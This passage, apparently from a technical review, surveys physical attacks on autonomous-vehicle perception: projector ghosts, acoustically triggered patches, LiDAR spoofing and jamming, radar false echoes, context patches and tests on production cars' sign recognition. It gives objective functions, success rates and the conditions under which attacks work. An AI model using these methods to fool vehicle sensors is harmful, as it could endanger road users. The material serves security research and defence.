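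The ghost lies on the line through the light source and the centre of the picture, and its distance from the centre is proportional to the source's distance from the centre. An attacker who has measured that ratio on a similar camera can work out where the light must come from to make the ghost cover a sign.

Automatic exposure helps the attacker. When a bright light enters the lens, the camera darkens the whole picture to compensate. Man and colleagues modelled this as

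γ = E / (E + I)

where γ is the brightness the real scene keeps, E is the light from the surroundings and I is the light from the projector. If the two are equal, the real sign appears half as bright, and the ghost stands out more clearly.

To create a phantom (a "creation attack"), the team projected the ghost over an empty background. To cause a misclassification (an "alteration"), they projected it over a real sign. In the first version, they shrank a picture of the desired sign to fit the ghost. At one metre, the classifier gave the intended label for 41 percent of phantoms and 33 percent of alterations. At five metres, where the ghost could fit only 2 by 2 blocks of colour, the rates were 10 percent and zero.

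The phantom results need careful interpretation because Man and colleagues cropped the picture to the ghost and gave the crop to a classifier that chooses among eight kinds of sign. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and the result at five metres is no better. Better evidence for a phantom comes from a single example in which the detector YOLOv3, working on the whole picture, found and labelled a projected stop sign.

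Optimising the blocks of colour against the classifier helped considerably, especially at longer distances. The team then tested alteration outdoors, with the camera on the bonnet of a car at a junction and the projector about four metres away. The attack failed completely at noon, and succeeded 51 percent of the time at dusk and 43 percent at night. Turning a stop sign into a yield sign, however, succeeded every time at dusk and at night. The result also depends on the lens. On a second camera with a simpler lens, the phantom attack worked 75 percent of the time at one metre and 12.5 percent at four.

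These attacks fill the two cells for sensors that Shapira and colleagues left empty in their 2022 grid.

| Attack on a camera | Misclassification | Hiding | Phantom object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, sticker | Classifier | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zolfi and colleagues, optimised film | Not tested | Detectors | Not tested |
| Zolfi and colleagues, plain films | Tesla, traffic light | Tesla, stop sign | Not tested |
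| Man and colleagues, projector | Classifier | Not tested | Classifier; one example on a detector |
| Han and colleagues, display | Classifier | Detectors | Not tested |

The evidence for misclassification is weakest for detectors. Every wrong label in the table came from a classifier, except for the Tesla's traffic light.

### Sound, and a patch that needs it

Many cameras use motion sensors, which contain tiny moving parts, to steady their pictures. Sound at the right pitch makes these parts resonate, and the sensor registers movement that didn't happen. The camera compensates for the false movement and blurs the picture. Ji, Cheng and colleagues used this effect in *Poltergeist* (2021), choosing a blur that makes a detector err. Khan and colleagues list all three goals for that attack: hiding, phantoms and untargeted misclassification.

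Zhu and colleagues used the same effect as a trigger. An ordinary adversarial patch affects every car that passes, so testers may discover it. Their TPatch is adversarial only in a picture with a particular blur. The attacker leaves the patch in the scene and directs sound at the camera of one chosen car to produce that blur.

The loss therefore has one part for each condition. For hiding, they minimised the average of

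−log( 1 − max(o · c) ) on blurred images + λ · ( −log(o · c) ) on sharp images

where o is objectness and c is the class score of the object that carries the patch. The first part is small when no box reports the object, and the second when the detector reports it with high confidence. For a phantom, the two conditions change places, so that the patch looks like a stop sign only when blurred. Additional terms place the boxes correctly, smooth the colours and make the patch resemble a harmless picture.

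An attacker can't produce every kind of blur with sound. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured the blur that sound caused in a real camera, described it by its strength and direction, and trained the patch on similar blurs. They used weaker blurs and blurs in other directions as further examples in which the patch should do nothing.

In digital tests, an attack counted as successful only if the patch worked with the blur and did nothing without it. The average success rates were 88 percent for hiding and 92 percent for phantoms on three detectors, and 86 percent for misclassification on eight classifiers. Rates varied widely between classes. On one classifier, the patch produced the label "traffic light" more than 99 percent of the time and "trolleybus" almost never.

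The team then drove a small autonomous vehicle towards printed patches at 5 km/h, with a smartphone as its camera, and reported results for the best 150 consecutive frames of about 300 in each video. On the model used to compute them, the patches hid a stop sign in all of these frames and produced a phantom in 86 percent. On the other detectors, the rates were 98 and 64 percent respectively. Choosing the best half of each video makes the attack look more reliable than it is. The comparison with blur alone is still informative because it uses the same measure, and with the same kind of sound but no patch, the detector missed the stop sign in only 3.3 percent of frames. This doesn't contradict the earlier acoustic attack, which chose its blur to cause errors without a patch.

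With the sound off, the patch took effect by accident in an average of 0.2 to 2.2 percent of frames in tests that varied the vehicle's speed and the road surface. When the sound came from the roadside, the attack worked from up to about six metres away.

TPatch needs two entries for placement because it combines a patch in the scene with sound that interferes with the sensor. The hiding version puts the patch on a real stop sign, so its placements are the target and the sensor. The phantom version puts the patch on a separate board, so its placements are a purpose-made object and the sensor. Listing only the patch would suggest that every passing car is at risk, and listing only the sound would suggest that the attacker needs nothing in the scene.

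### Adding points to a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR accepts any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while its receiver is active. An echo from a surface five metres away returns after 33 nanoseconds. An attacker ten metres away can't imitate that echo by replying to the pulse, because the pulse takes 33 nanoseconds to reach the attacker and the reply takes another 33 to return. A direct reply can only create points beyond the attacker's position. To create a nearer point, the attacker has to predict the next pulse and fire before it arrives.

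According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Petit and colleagues first created false points by relaying a LiDAR's pulses from another location, and Shin and colleagues then learned to place the points at chosen distances, even very close to the car.

Adding false points to a LiDAR scan is not enough to make a perception system report a false object. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, repeated Shin's attack and fed the resulting points to Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. Apollo reported no obstacle for any of the shapes they tried, including a wall. The false points covered only about 8 degrees horizontally, which at five metres is a strip roughly 70 centimetres wide, much narrower than a car.

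The attackers then optimised the points against Apollo's neural network. The network divides the ground into a grid and gives each cell an objectness score, and the software groups high-scoring cells into obstacles. The attackers had to raise the scores of enough neighbouring cells using only changes that their laser could produce, such as shifting the whole group of points. Gradient descent alone succeeded 30 percent of the time because it often stopped at a poor solution. Starting it from many positions raised the rate to about 75 percent.

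In Apollo's simulator, one phantom obstacle made a moving car brake hard and another kept a car waiting at a junction indefinitely. Cao and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the network. They measured what their laser could do on only one sensor, the VLP-16, but expected the results to extend to a more advanced model with a similar design.

### Removing points, and what newer sensors changed

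An attacker can hide an object from a LiDAR by replacing the object's echoes with false ones. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a version that depends on a filter in the sensor, which discards echoes that seem to come from very close, such as from the sensor's own housing. When the attackers timed their pulses to fall in this range, the sensor discarded the false echo and did not report the real one either, so the obstacle left no points. This version also requires the attacker to know when the LiDAR will send its next pulse.

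Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict when to send a false echo. Some also give each pulse a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint, and reject echoes without it. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine LiDARs of both generations to find out which earlier claims about spoofing still held.

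*Revisiting LiDAR Spoofing Attack Capabilities against Object Detection* confirms that the main abilities earlier papers had assumed hold on the VLP-16. But its first version reports that these assumptions failed on the other eight sensors, all more recent. The 2019 attack needs precise control over where each false point appears, so it is the kind of attack that random timing disrupts most. Its 75 percent success rate is a result for an old sensor and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

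The same study introduced a removal attack that does not require predicting the timing of the LiDAR's pulses. The attacker sends pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so nearly every measurement picks up a false echo. These echoes replace the real object's points with points at random distances, and the detector no longer finds the object's shape. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that newer sensors largely stopped the injection of false objects, but that the removal attack worked on both older and newer sensors.

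*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes fast pulsing as one of the most effective attacks on LiDAR. Software that receives only the finished point cloud can't undo the damage, because the false points look statistically like real ones and almost no trace of the scene remains.

Fingerprinting also protects less than it seemed to in 2023. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), attackers who adapt to the fingerprint have defeated the commercial versions that rely on timing alone. The paper's chip marks each pulse by its strength as well as its timing, and preserved 73 percent of the point cloud under attack. The paper describes the danger of attackers erasing pedestrians, so it doesn't show that they can again place a chosen phantom in front of a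 modern LiDAR.

Aiming is still a practical obstacle. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that an attacker who injects false points has to keep the laser on the sensor and synchronized with its scan, which is hard to do against a moving car. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) avoids this problem by using mirrors in the scene to divert the LiDAR's own beams, which adds or removes objects without sending any energy into the sensor. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) still injects points, but does so to corrupt the car's estimate of its own position, regardless of what its detector reports.

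### False radar echoes

A car's radar sends chirps, short radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has reached a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance to the object. An attacker who transmits a matching chirp with a chosen delay can therefore create a false echo at a chosen distance.

Khan and colleagues review seven studies that attack radar alone. In five of them, the attacker sends radio signals into the sensor, and in the other two the attacker places objects in the scene. The five signal studies cover all three goals. Sun and colleagues created phantom obstacles, Hunt and colleagues made real vehicles vanish, and Khan and colleagues label a study by Hadad and colleagues as misclassification.

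Unlike cameras and LiDAR, radar measures speed directly, so an attack can also corrupt that measurement. Nallabolu and colleagues did this by falsifying the frequency shift that radar uses to measure speed. The radar still detects the vehicle ahead but reports the wrong speed for it, so the car behind can misjudge whether that vehicle is braking or accelerating.

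## How can a pattern affect objects it does not touch?

A detector's scores for an object depend on much more of the picture than the object itself. A perturbation elsewhere in the frame can therefore change those scores without covering any part of the object or interfering with the camera.

### How a distant pattern reaches a score

In a convolutional network, each layer computes each feature from a small window of the previous layer. If every window is three features wide, a feature in the first layer depends on a strip of 3 pixels, one in the second layer on 5, and one in the tenth on 21. Most networks also shrink the picture between layers, which makes this width grow much faster. The part of the picture that can influence a feature, called its receptive field, can cover the whole picture in the last layers.

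Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, a paper on defending detectors, give a formula for the largest number of features that a patch can change, counted along one side of the picture:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a picture is 416 pixels wide, with a patch 100 pixels wide in the middle. The picture has one feature every 32 pixels, which makes 13 per side and 169 in total. If the receptive field is 33 pixels wide, the patch can change at most 5 features per side, or 25 in total. If the receptive field is as wide as the picture, the patch can change all 169.

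How much a pattern changes a feature within its reach depends on how much weight the network gives to the surroundings. The network learns to use them in training because boats are usually on water and cars on roads, so the surroundings help it make fewer errors on ordinary pictures. An attacker searches for a pattern that the network treats as strong evidence against an object elsewhere in the image.

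The early detector R-CNN ran its network separately on each candidate region, so a pattern outside a region could not affect that region's label (Saha, Subramanya et al., 2019, *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*). YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN process the whole image once, which is much faster but lets the surroundings influence every result.

A pattern can also crowd out the regions that contain real objects. Faster R-CNN considers about 20,000 regions and passes on only those that score well, so a patch that produces many high-scoring regions can displace the others. Liu and colleagues found that the regions were spread across the picture without DPatch but clustered at the patch when it was placed in the corner. The same happened with YOLO, but crowding out can't be the cause there, because each grid cell has its own fixed number of boxes. The patch must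 have lowered the scores in other cells, which again requires a large receptive field.

### Suppressing a whole scene

DPatch appeared extremely effective in 2018. The untargeted version lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 75.1 to 2.9 percent. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered YOLO's from 65.7 percent to zero, but the scores for the 20 classes in their table average 3.4 percent.

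The targeted version's effect depended heavily on the chosen class. Against Faster R-CNN, a patch trained as "cow" reduced mean average precision to 0.4 percent and one trained as "tv" reduced it to 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for "bike" and 34 percent for "boat". Patch size mattered much less, as widening the "cow" patch from 20 to 80 pixels lowered the figure only from 0.38 to 0.29 percent.

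Lee and Kolter identified a serious flaw in these results a year later, in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. Liu and colleagues had not restricted the patch to valid pixel values, so their search could make a pixel brighter than white or darker than black. No printer or screen could show such a pixel, and no ordinary image file could store it.

Lee and Kolter also used a different objective. They chose the patch P to

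maximise the average over images and placements t of J( f( X′(P, t) ), y )

where J is the detector's training loss and y is the correct list of objects. DPatch instead minimises the loss for a false list that contains only the patch. Lee and Kolter suspect that this gives the search too little reason to suppress anything else. In YOLO, the false list assigns the patch to a single grid cell, and that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, it incurs little further penalty for reporting the real objects too. With the correct list, every cell that overlaps a real object contributes.

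They compared the two methods on YOLOv3. The table gives mean average precision in percent, at two confidence thresholds.

| Patch | Any pixel values, threshold 0.001 | Valid pixel values, threshold 0.001 | Valid pixel values, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch | 9.2 | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter's patch | 0.25 | 13.8 | 7.2 |

DPatch lost most of its effect when limited to valid pixel values. Part of the loss came from other changes in the tests, because the patch stayed in the top left corner in the first test but varied in position, size, angle and brightness in the other two. Lee and Kolter summarise their own result as a fall from 55.4 percent to single digits, but those two figures come from different thresholds. The fall is still large when the threshold is the same, from 55.4 to 13.8 percent at one threshold and from 40.9 to 7.2 percent at the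 other.

It is less clear how much of this fall comes from missed objects, because confident false boxes alone can lower average precision. Raising the loss for the correct list is also nearly the same as Chow and colleagues' later objective for fabrication. Lee and Kolter's patch attracted most of the candidate boxes and developed zebra-like stripes, and at the lower threshold zebras had the lowest average precision of any class. One would expect this if the detector reported false zebras at the patch.

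### What happens without context

Saha and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this ambiguity. They put a patch covering less than 6 percent of the picture in the top left corner. They used only pictures in which no object of the attacked class overlapped the patch, and they removed every false detection at the patch before computing average precision. Any remaining fall in average precision therefore had to come from changes in detection elsewhere in the picture.

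One universal patch was trained for each of 20 classes to lower the class score at the positions of real objects, without targeting the objectness score. On images not used in training, the patches lowered YOLOv2's mean average precision from 76.9 to 56.2 percent. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, a plain white square and a square of random noise had no harmful effect, so simply adding something to the corner doesn't explain the drop.

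The effect varied greatly between classes. Average precision fell from 79 to 30 percent for aeroplanes and from 88 to 42 percent for trains, but stayed at 77 percent for dining tables. Aeroplanes and trains may be more vulnerable because the detector relies more on their backgrounds, which are usually sky or tracks. On street pictures from the KITTI driving dataset, average precision fell from 59 to 32 percent for cars and from 52 to 34 percent for people.

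Saha and colleagues then limited the detector's use of context and attacked each new version separately. One method added a penalty during training. For each detected box, they computed how strongly its score depended on the features at each position, and scaled these values so that they added up to one. They then minimised

L = − (sum of the values at positions inside the box)

which is lowest when the score depends only on features inside the box. Another method pasted objects into unrelated scenes, so that the surroundings became poor evidence. In a third version, they changed the network itself to give it a smaller receptive field. The table gives mean average precision in percent.

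| Version of YOLOv2 | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Penalty for using context | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Trained on out-of-place objects | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Smaller receptive field | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The last row is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the patch stopped working once it was out of reach. But the altered detector is a poor defense, because it is 17 points less accurate than the ordinary one on ordinary pictures and only three points more accurate under attack. The penalty lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point and roughly halves the damage from the attack. All these tests used stored pictures.

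### Changing the background to relabel moving objects

Semantic segmentation systems label every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. They have no boxes for a patch to attract, so they show the effect of context more directly. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019), the attacker may change only static background, such as road and buildings, and tries to make the network label vehicles and people as the nearest kind of background.

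The attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

Σ over target pixels of J( f(X + M · δ)_j, t_j ) + Σ over other pixels of J( f(X + M · δ)_j, y_j )

The mask M is 0 on the moving objects, so the attacker cannot change their pixels. For pixel j, t_j is the label the attacker wants and y_j is the label the network normally gives. The attacker uses the first sum to relabel the moving objects and the second to keep the normal labels in the rest of the picture.

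Nakka and Salzmann then kept the change at least a set distance from every moving object. The pictures came from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and were 1,024 by 512 pixels. Accuracy in the table was measured without an attack, using mean intersection over union, which shows how well the labelled regions match the true ones. The other columns give the percentage of target pixels that received the attacker's label. The search stopped when this percentage reached 90.

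| Network | Accuracy | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

FCN, the oldest of these designs, uses little information from distant parts of the image, and the attack almost completely failed on it from 50 pixels away. The other four combine information over wider areas. PSANet connects every position in its feature map to every other, and the attack still changed the labels of nearly half the target pixels when the perturbation was at least 150 pixels away.

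Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to such attacks, but the use of distant context explains their results better than accuracy does. DRN is slightly less accurate than FCN but more vulnerable, and DANet is hardly more accurate than FCN but far more vulnerable.

The changes in this test were faint and covered all the background beyond the minimum distance. A single universal patch in the middle of the picture is closer to something an attacker could print. A patch covering 2.3 percent of the picture changed 60 percent of PSANet's labels, but only 11 percent of PSPNet's and 4 percent of FCN's. A patch covering 9 percent changed 90, 83 and 18 percent, respectively. These percentages include pixels under the patch, so part of the effect on FCN is direct. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that a small sticker in a fixed place could make moving objects disappear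 from a network's output, but they tested only stored pictures.

### From the frame to the street

In 2022, Shapira and colleagues wrote that patches placed at a position in the frame, such as DPatch, do not transfer to the real world. They gave this as a reason for putting their own patch on the car, but did not test the claim.

Shapira and colleagues are right about DPatch, if only because its pixel values are impossible. A fixed position in the frame is also unrealistic for a moving camera, because a poster on a wall drifts across the picture as a car approaches. For a fixed surveillance camera, however, a position in the frame corresponds to a real place. An attacker can also train a patch at random positions, as Lee and Kolter did. Shapira and colleagues' table of earlier work lists one patch for use anywhere in the frame as physically tested, the "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues,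 although it was tested against classifiers.

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam connected to YOLOv3. The detector stopped reporting objects that the patch did not cover, including moving ones, as long as the patch was steady. This disproves the general claim that such patches cannot work in the physical world. But the demonstration did not include success rates, and the effect weakened with distance. A patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and it failed against those the detector was most confident about.

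*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports a failed test of printed patches photographed from above by a drone. In digital tests, the patches had produced false detections inside their own area and suppressed detections of neighbouring objects. The researchers expected the printed patches to stop working above some altitude, but found no frame in which they worked as intended. A patch on the roof of a Jeep also had no apparent effect, so placement beside the target can't have been the only problem.

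### On the car or around it

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the two placements most directly in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They tried to hide cars from a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures. One pattern covered part of the car's roof. The other consisted of three strips on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside it without altering the vehicle. They optimised both patterns to lower the highest objectness score in the picture.

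For the physical test, they filmed cars in a side street from the tenth floor of a building. The table shows how far each pattern lowered the car's objectness score, in percent. The physical figures compare average scores from videos of parked cars in sunlight, with and without the pattern.

| Test | On the roof | Around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, random pattern | 29 | 22 |
| Digital, optimised pattern | 71 | 81 |
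| Physical, grey car | 75 | 57 |
| Physical, white car | 72 | 25 |

The strips did better than the roof pattern on the computer but worse in the street, even though their total printed area was nearly twice as large. Unaltered cars in the team's example pictures scored about 0.9. From that starting point, the strips would lower the grey car's score to about 0.39 and the white car's to about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the grey car and report the white one. The comparison covers only two cars in one street, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same for both cars.

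Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part. Three strips again lowered objectness more than the roof pattern did, by 86 percent compared with 73 percent, but two strips lowered it by only 67 percent. The roof pattern reduced mean average precision slightly more, from 56.2 to 6.0 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the three strips. Whether patterns around the car work better digitally therefore depends on the measure. The physical results in the paper are those of Du and colleagues, so they don't add a second street test.

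Woo and Lee offer a plausible explanation for the loss of effect outdoors. A roof pattern moves with the car, but the strips work only in combination with the car. That combination changes if the car is parked slightly out of place, the viewpoint shifts or something lies across a strip.

### Patterns underneath the target

A background can work much better physically if it completely surrounds the object. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, placed model aeroplanes on a printed pattern and photographed them from above. They composed the pattern as

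P_c = T · M_fg + P · M_bg

where T is a picture of the plane, M_fg is a mask for its outline and M_bg is a mask for everything around it. The search could change only P, the part outside the outline, and lowered the average objectness score of the detected planes.

The table gives the average confidence with which four detectors reported 18 model planes. The comparison patch uses the method Thys and colleagues developed to hide people.

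| Detector | No pattern | Thys and colleagues' method | Background computed on this detector | Background computed on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.752 | 0.264 | 0.128 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.827 | 0 | 0.034 |

The background pattern nearly always hid the planes, and it also worked well on detectors it was not computed on. The pattern computed on YOLOv5 fooled Faster R-CNN more often than the pattern computed on Faster R-CNN itself, which left four of the 18 planes with a confidence above 0.9.

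These results seem to contradict those of Du and colleagues, but the two tests differ in several ways. The background reached the plane's edge on all sides, whereas the strips left the car's immediate surroundings unchanged. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper on the same attack, notes that patches generally become stronger as they grow larger and closer to the target. The planes were also scale models, so the test involved no haze and far less distance than real aerial photography. It is good evidence that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but weaker evidence that it would hide a real aircraft from a satellite.

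A background pattern also doesn't have to act from as far away as a patch in the corner. An aeroplane fills only part of its bounding box, and the ground shows in the gaps between the wings and tail. Much of the pattern therefore lies inside the box and would affect even a detector that ignored everything outside the box. Xiang and Mittal separate patches close to an object from those far away, and certified defences give different guarantees for the two. In the two-way classification, both count as elsewhere in the frame.

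The longer paper describes a training method meant to make the pattern hide both an object standing on it and one nearby. Lian and colleagues could not match the outline of one model plane to all the different aircraft in their training pictures, so they pasted the pattern, with the model plane in the middle, next to a real aircraft instead of underneath it. The detector could then report both planes, and the search lowered the scores of both.

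Transformers, a newer design, use attention, a calculation in which each part of the picture draws information from other parts according to learned weights. If attention spans the whole picture, a pattern anywhere can affect any object from the first layer on. Swin Transformer restricts attention to windows and shifts these between layers, so information spreads more gradually. Its failure on the model planes shows that a transformer can be vulnerable to a nearby background, but is little evidence about the effect of a patch on the far side of the picture.

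Nakka and Salzmann's results give some indirect evidence on longer distances. DANet and PSANet are convolutional networks with added modules that combine features from every position in the picture. With the perturbation at least 150 pixels away, the attack changed 10 percent of the target pixels on DANet and 47 percent on PSANet. Networks that connect the whole picture can therefore differ in how strongly a distant pattern affects them, so the effect on a full transformer has to be measured for each model.

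## Does fooling the detector make the whole system fail?

Most of the success rates so far count single frames in which a detector's output was wrong. Before a car acts, its software also stores the signs it has read, tracks objects across frames, compares sensor readings and plans a path. Each of these steps can cancel a detector's error or prolong it, depending largely on the attacker's goal.

### Hiding signs from production cars

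In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published hiding attacks on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they identify only as C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both, giving five functions to attack.

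Wang, Xie and colleagues chose the three attacks whose printed signs had already fooled models other than the ones used to compute them. These were the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the hiding pattern of Zhao and colleagues, and the hiding attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks. The models inside the cars are secret, so they computed each pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN and relied on it transferring to the cars' models. Three attacks, two models and five functions make 30 combinations.

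The researchers drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed-limit sign. All five functions displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper (%) | Combinations tested | Combinations that succeeded |
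|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1 | 10 | 1 |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 89.8 | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 51.6 (average) | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks were against C2's stop-sign recognition, and both patterns worked in all three runs. The same two methods failed to hide a speed-limit sign from the same car. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, although its designers had reported success in their own testing on a production car.

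In the last row, the 51.6 percent measures errors by research models, while the 6.67 percent is the share of combinations in which a car failed to display the sign at all. Some of the drop therefore comes from the stricter standard. The 30 combinations involve only five functions, so 6.67 percent is a poor estimate of the risk to a car chosen at random. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four of them.

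A safer conclusion is that four of the five functions resisted every pattern and the fifth failed reliably against two of the six. An attacker who can obtain a C2 and test patterns on it in advance would care only about the fifth function.

### Signs that the car remembers

To find out why most attacks failed, the team parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. In every trial, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if it were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and C2 kept displaying the stop sign until then. C1 retained no signs, but the other three cars discarded a sign only after passing its position, however long that took. The team calls this behaviour spatial memorization.

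This makes hiding much harder. If one second is enough for the car to store a sign, an approach that lasts five seconds gives it five chances, and the attack has to succeed at every one. A phantom sign has to succeed only once, because the car then remembers it too. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability f, independently of the others. Then

hiding succeeds with probability f^m

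a phantom succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m

With five moments and a 50 percent chance at each, hiding succeeds 3.1 percent of the time and a phantom 96.9 percent.

For misclassification, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. Wang, Xie and colleagues raised this question but did not test it. If the car keeps its first reading, only the moment farthest from the sign counts. If a new reading replaces the old one, only the last moment counts for a speed limit. In both cases the outcome depends on a single moment, so the success rate stays at f. The table gives success rates in percent for five moments.

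| Goal | Where the attack must succeed | f = 20% | f = 50% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | At every moment | 0.03 | 3.1 | 59.0 |
| Misclassification | At one particular moment | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Phantom | At any one moment | 67.2 | 96.9 | Over 99.9 |

To work on nine out of ten approaches, a hiding attack would need about a 98 percent chance of success at each moment, while a phantom attack would need only about 37 percent.

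### How well the arithmetic fits the measurements

In practice, an attack's success rate changes with distance. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore divide the approach into n stretches and measure a separate rate f₁ to fₙ for each. Their formulas are

hiding: (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

phantom: 1 − [(1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

with m = d / (v · t). Here d is the distance at which the detector normally begins to find the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. If the rates are equal for both goals and the approach contains at least one full moment, a phantom is never harder than hiding.

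The value of t is the main weakness in the calculation. The parked-car test shows that one second is enough, but not whether a much shorter time would also be enough. At 30 mph, a 30-metre approach contains about two moments if t is one second and about 45 if t is a twentieth of a second. The team averaged over this whole range, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, so the revised rates depend partly on the ranges chosen.

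They applied the formula to the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs filmed outdoors at up to 30 metres. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Same model, frame average | Same model, with memory | Six other models, frame average | Six other models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
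| *Fooling the Eyes* | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

A hiding attack fails if the detector finds the object over even one range of distances. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The pattern from *Fooling the Eyes* worked in only 3 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

Including memory also reverses which goal succeeds more often. In single frames on the same model, Zhao and colleagues' hiding pattern was about three times as successful as their phantom poster. With memory included, the phantom succeeded 87.6 percent of the time and the hiding pattern 45.1 percent. On the six other models, the rates were 64.2 and 12.4 percent. Some refinements also lose their value when memory is included. For example, nesting one pattern inside another, as Zhao and colleagues did in their phantom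 poster, raised a phantom's success rate only from 98.2 to 100 percent.

The team points out that the average attack success rate on other models with memory, about 13 percent, is close to the low rate on the commercial cars, and suggests that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks often failed on the cars. The results for individual cars give this only mixed support, since no attack fooled C1, which has no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which does.

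The assumption that the moments are independent is also doubtful. At 5 mph a car needs about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with two to three seconds at ordinary speeds, so the rooftop test gave the cars many more chances to store a sign. If a pattern had succeeded 90 percent of the time at each of 13 independent moments, it would have worked for a whole run about a quarter of the time, and for three runs in a row less than 2 percent of the time. Yet all three runs gave the same result for each of the 30 combinations. This suggests that a pattern either fools a given car almost continuously or hardly affects it. Many of the failures may therefore be failures of transfer, which would have happened even if the cars had no memory. If the moments were perfectly correlated, an attack with a 50 percent chance would succeed half the time for either goal, and the gap would vanish. The figures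 of 3.1 and 96.9 percent are best read as showing how large the gap can get.

### Phantom signs on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars. The best evidence for phantoms comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but a detector classifies as a traffic sign. The pictures succeeded 97 percent of the time in tests with two types of sign on the sign-recognition systems of two production car brands.

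The difference from 6.67 percent is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but it doesn't measure the effect of memory because the attacks and test conditions also differed. Ma and colleagues also ran a driving simulation, in which their phantoms caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time and earlier phantom attacks never did. Needing only one success therefore does little to help an attacker whose pattern doesn't work on the model in question.

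### Tracking moving objects

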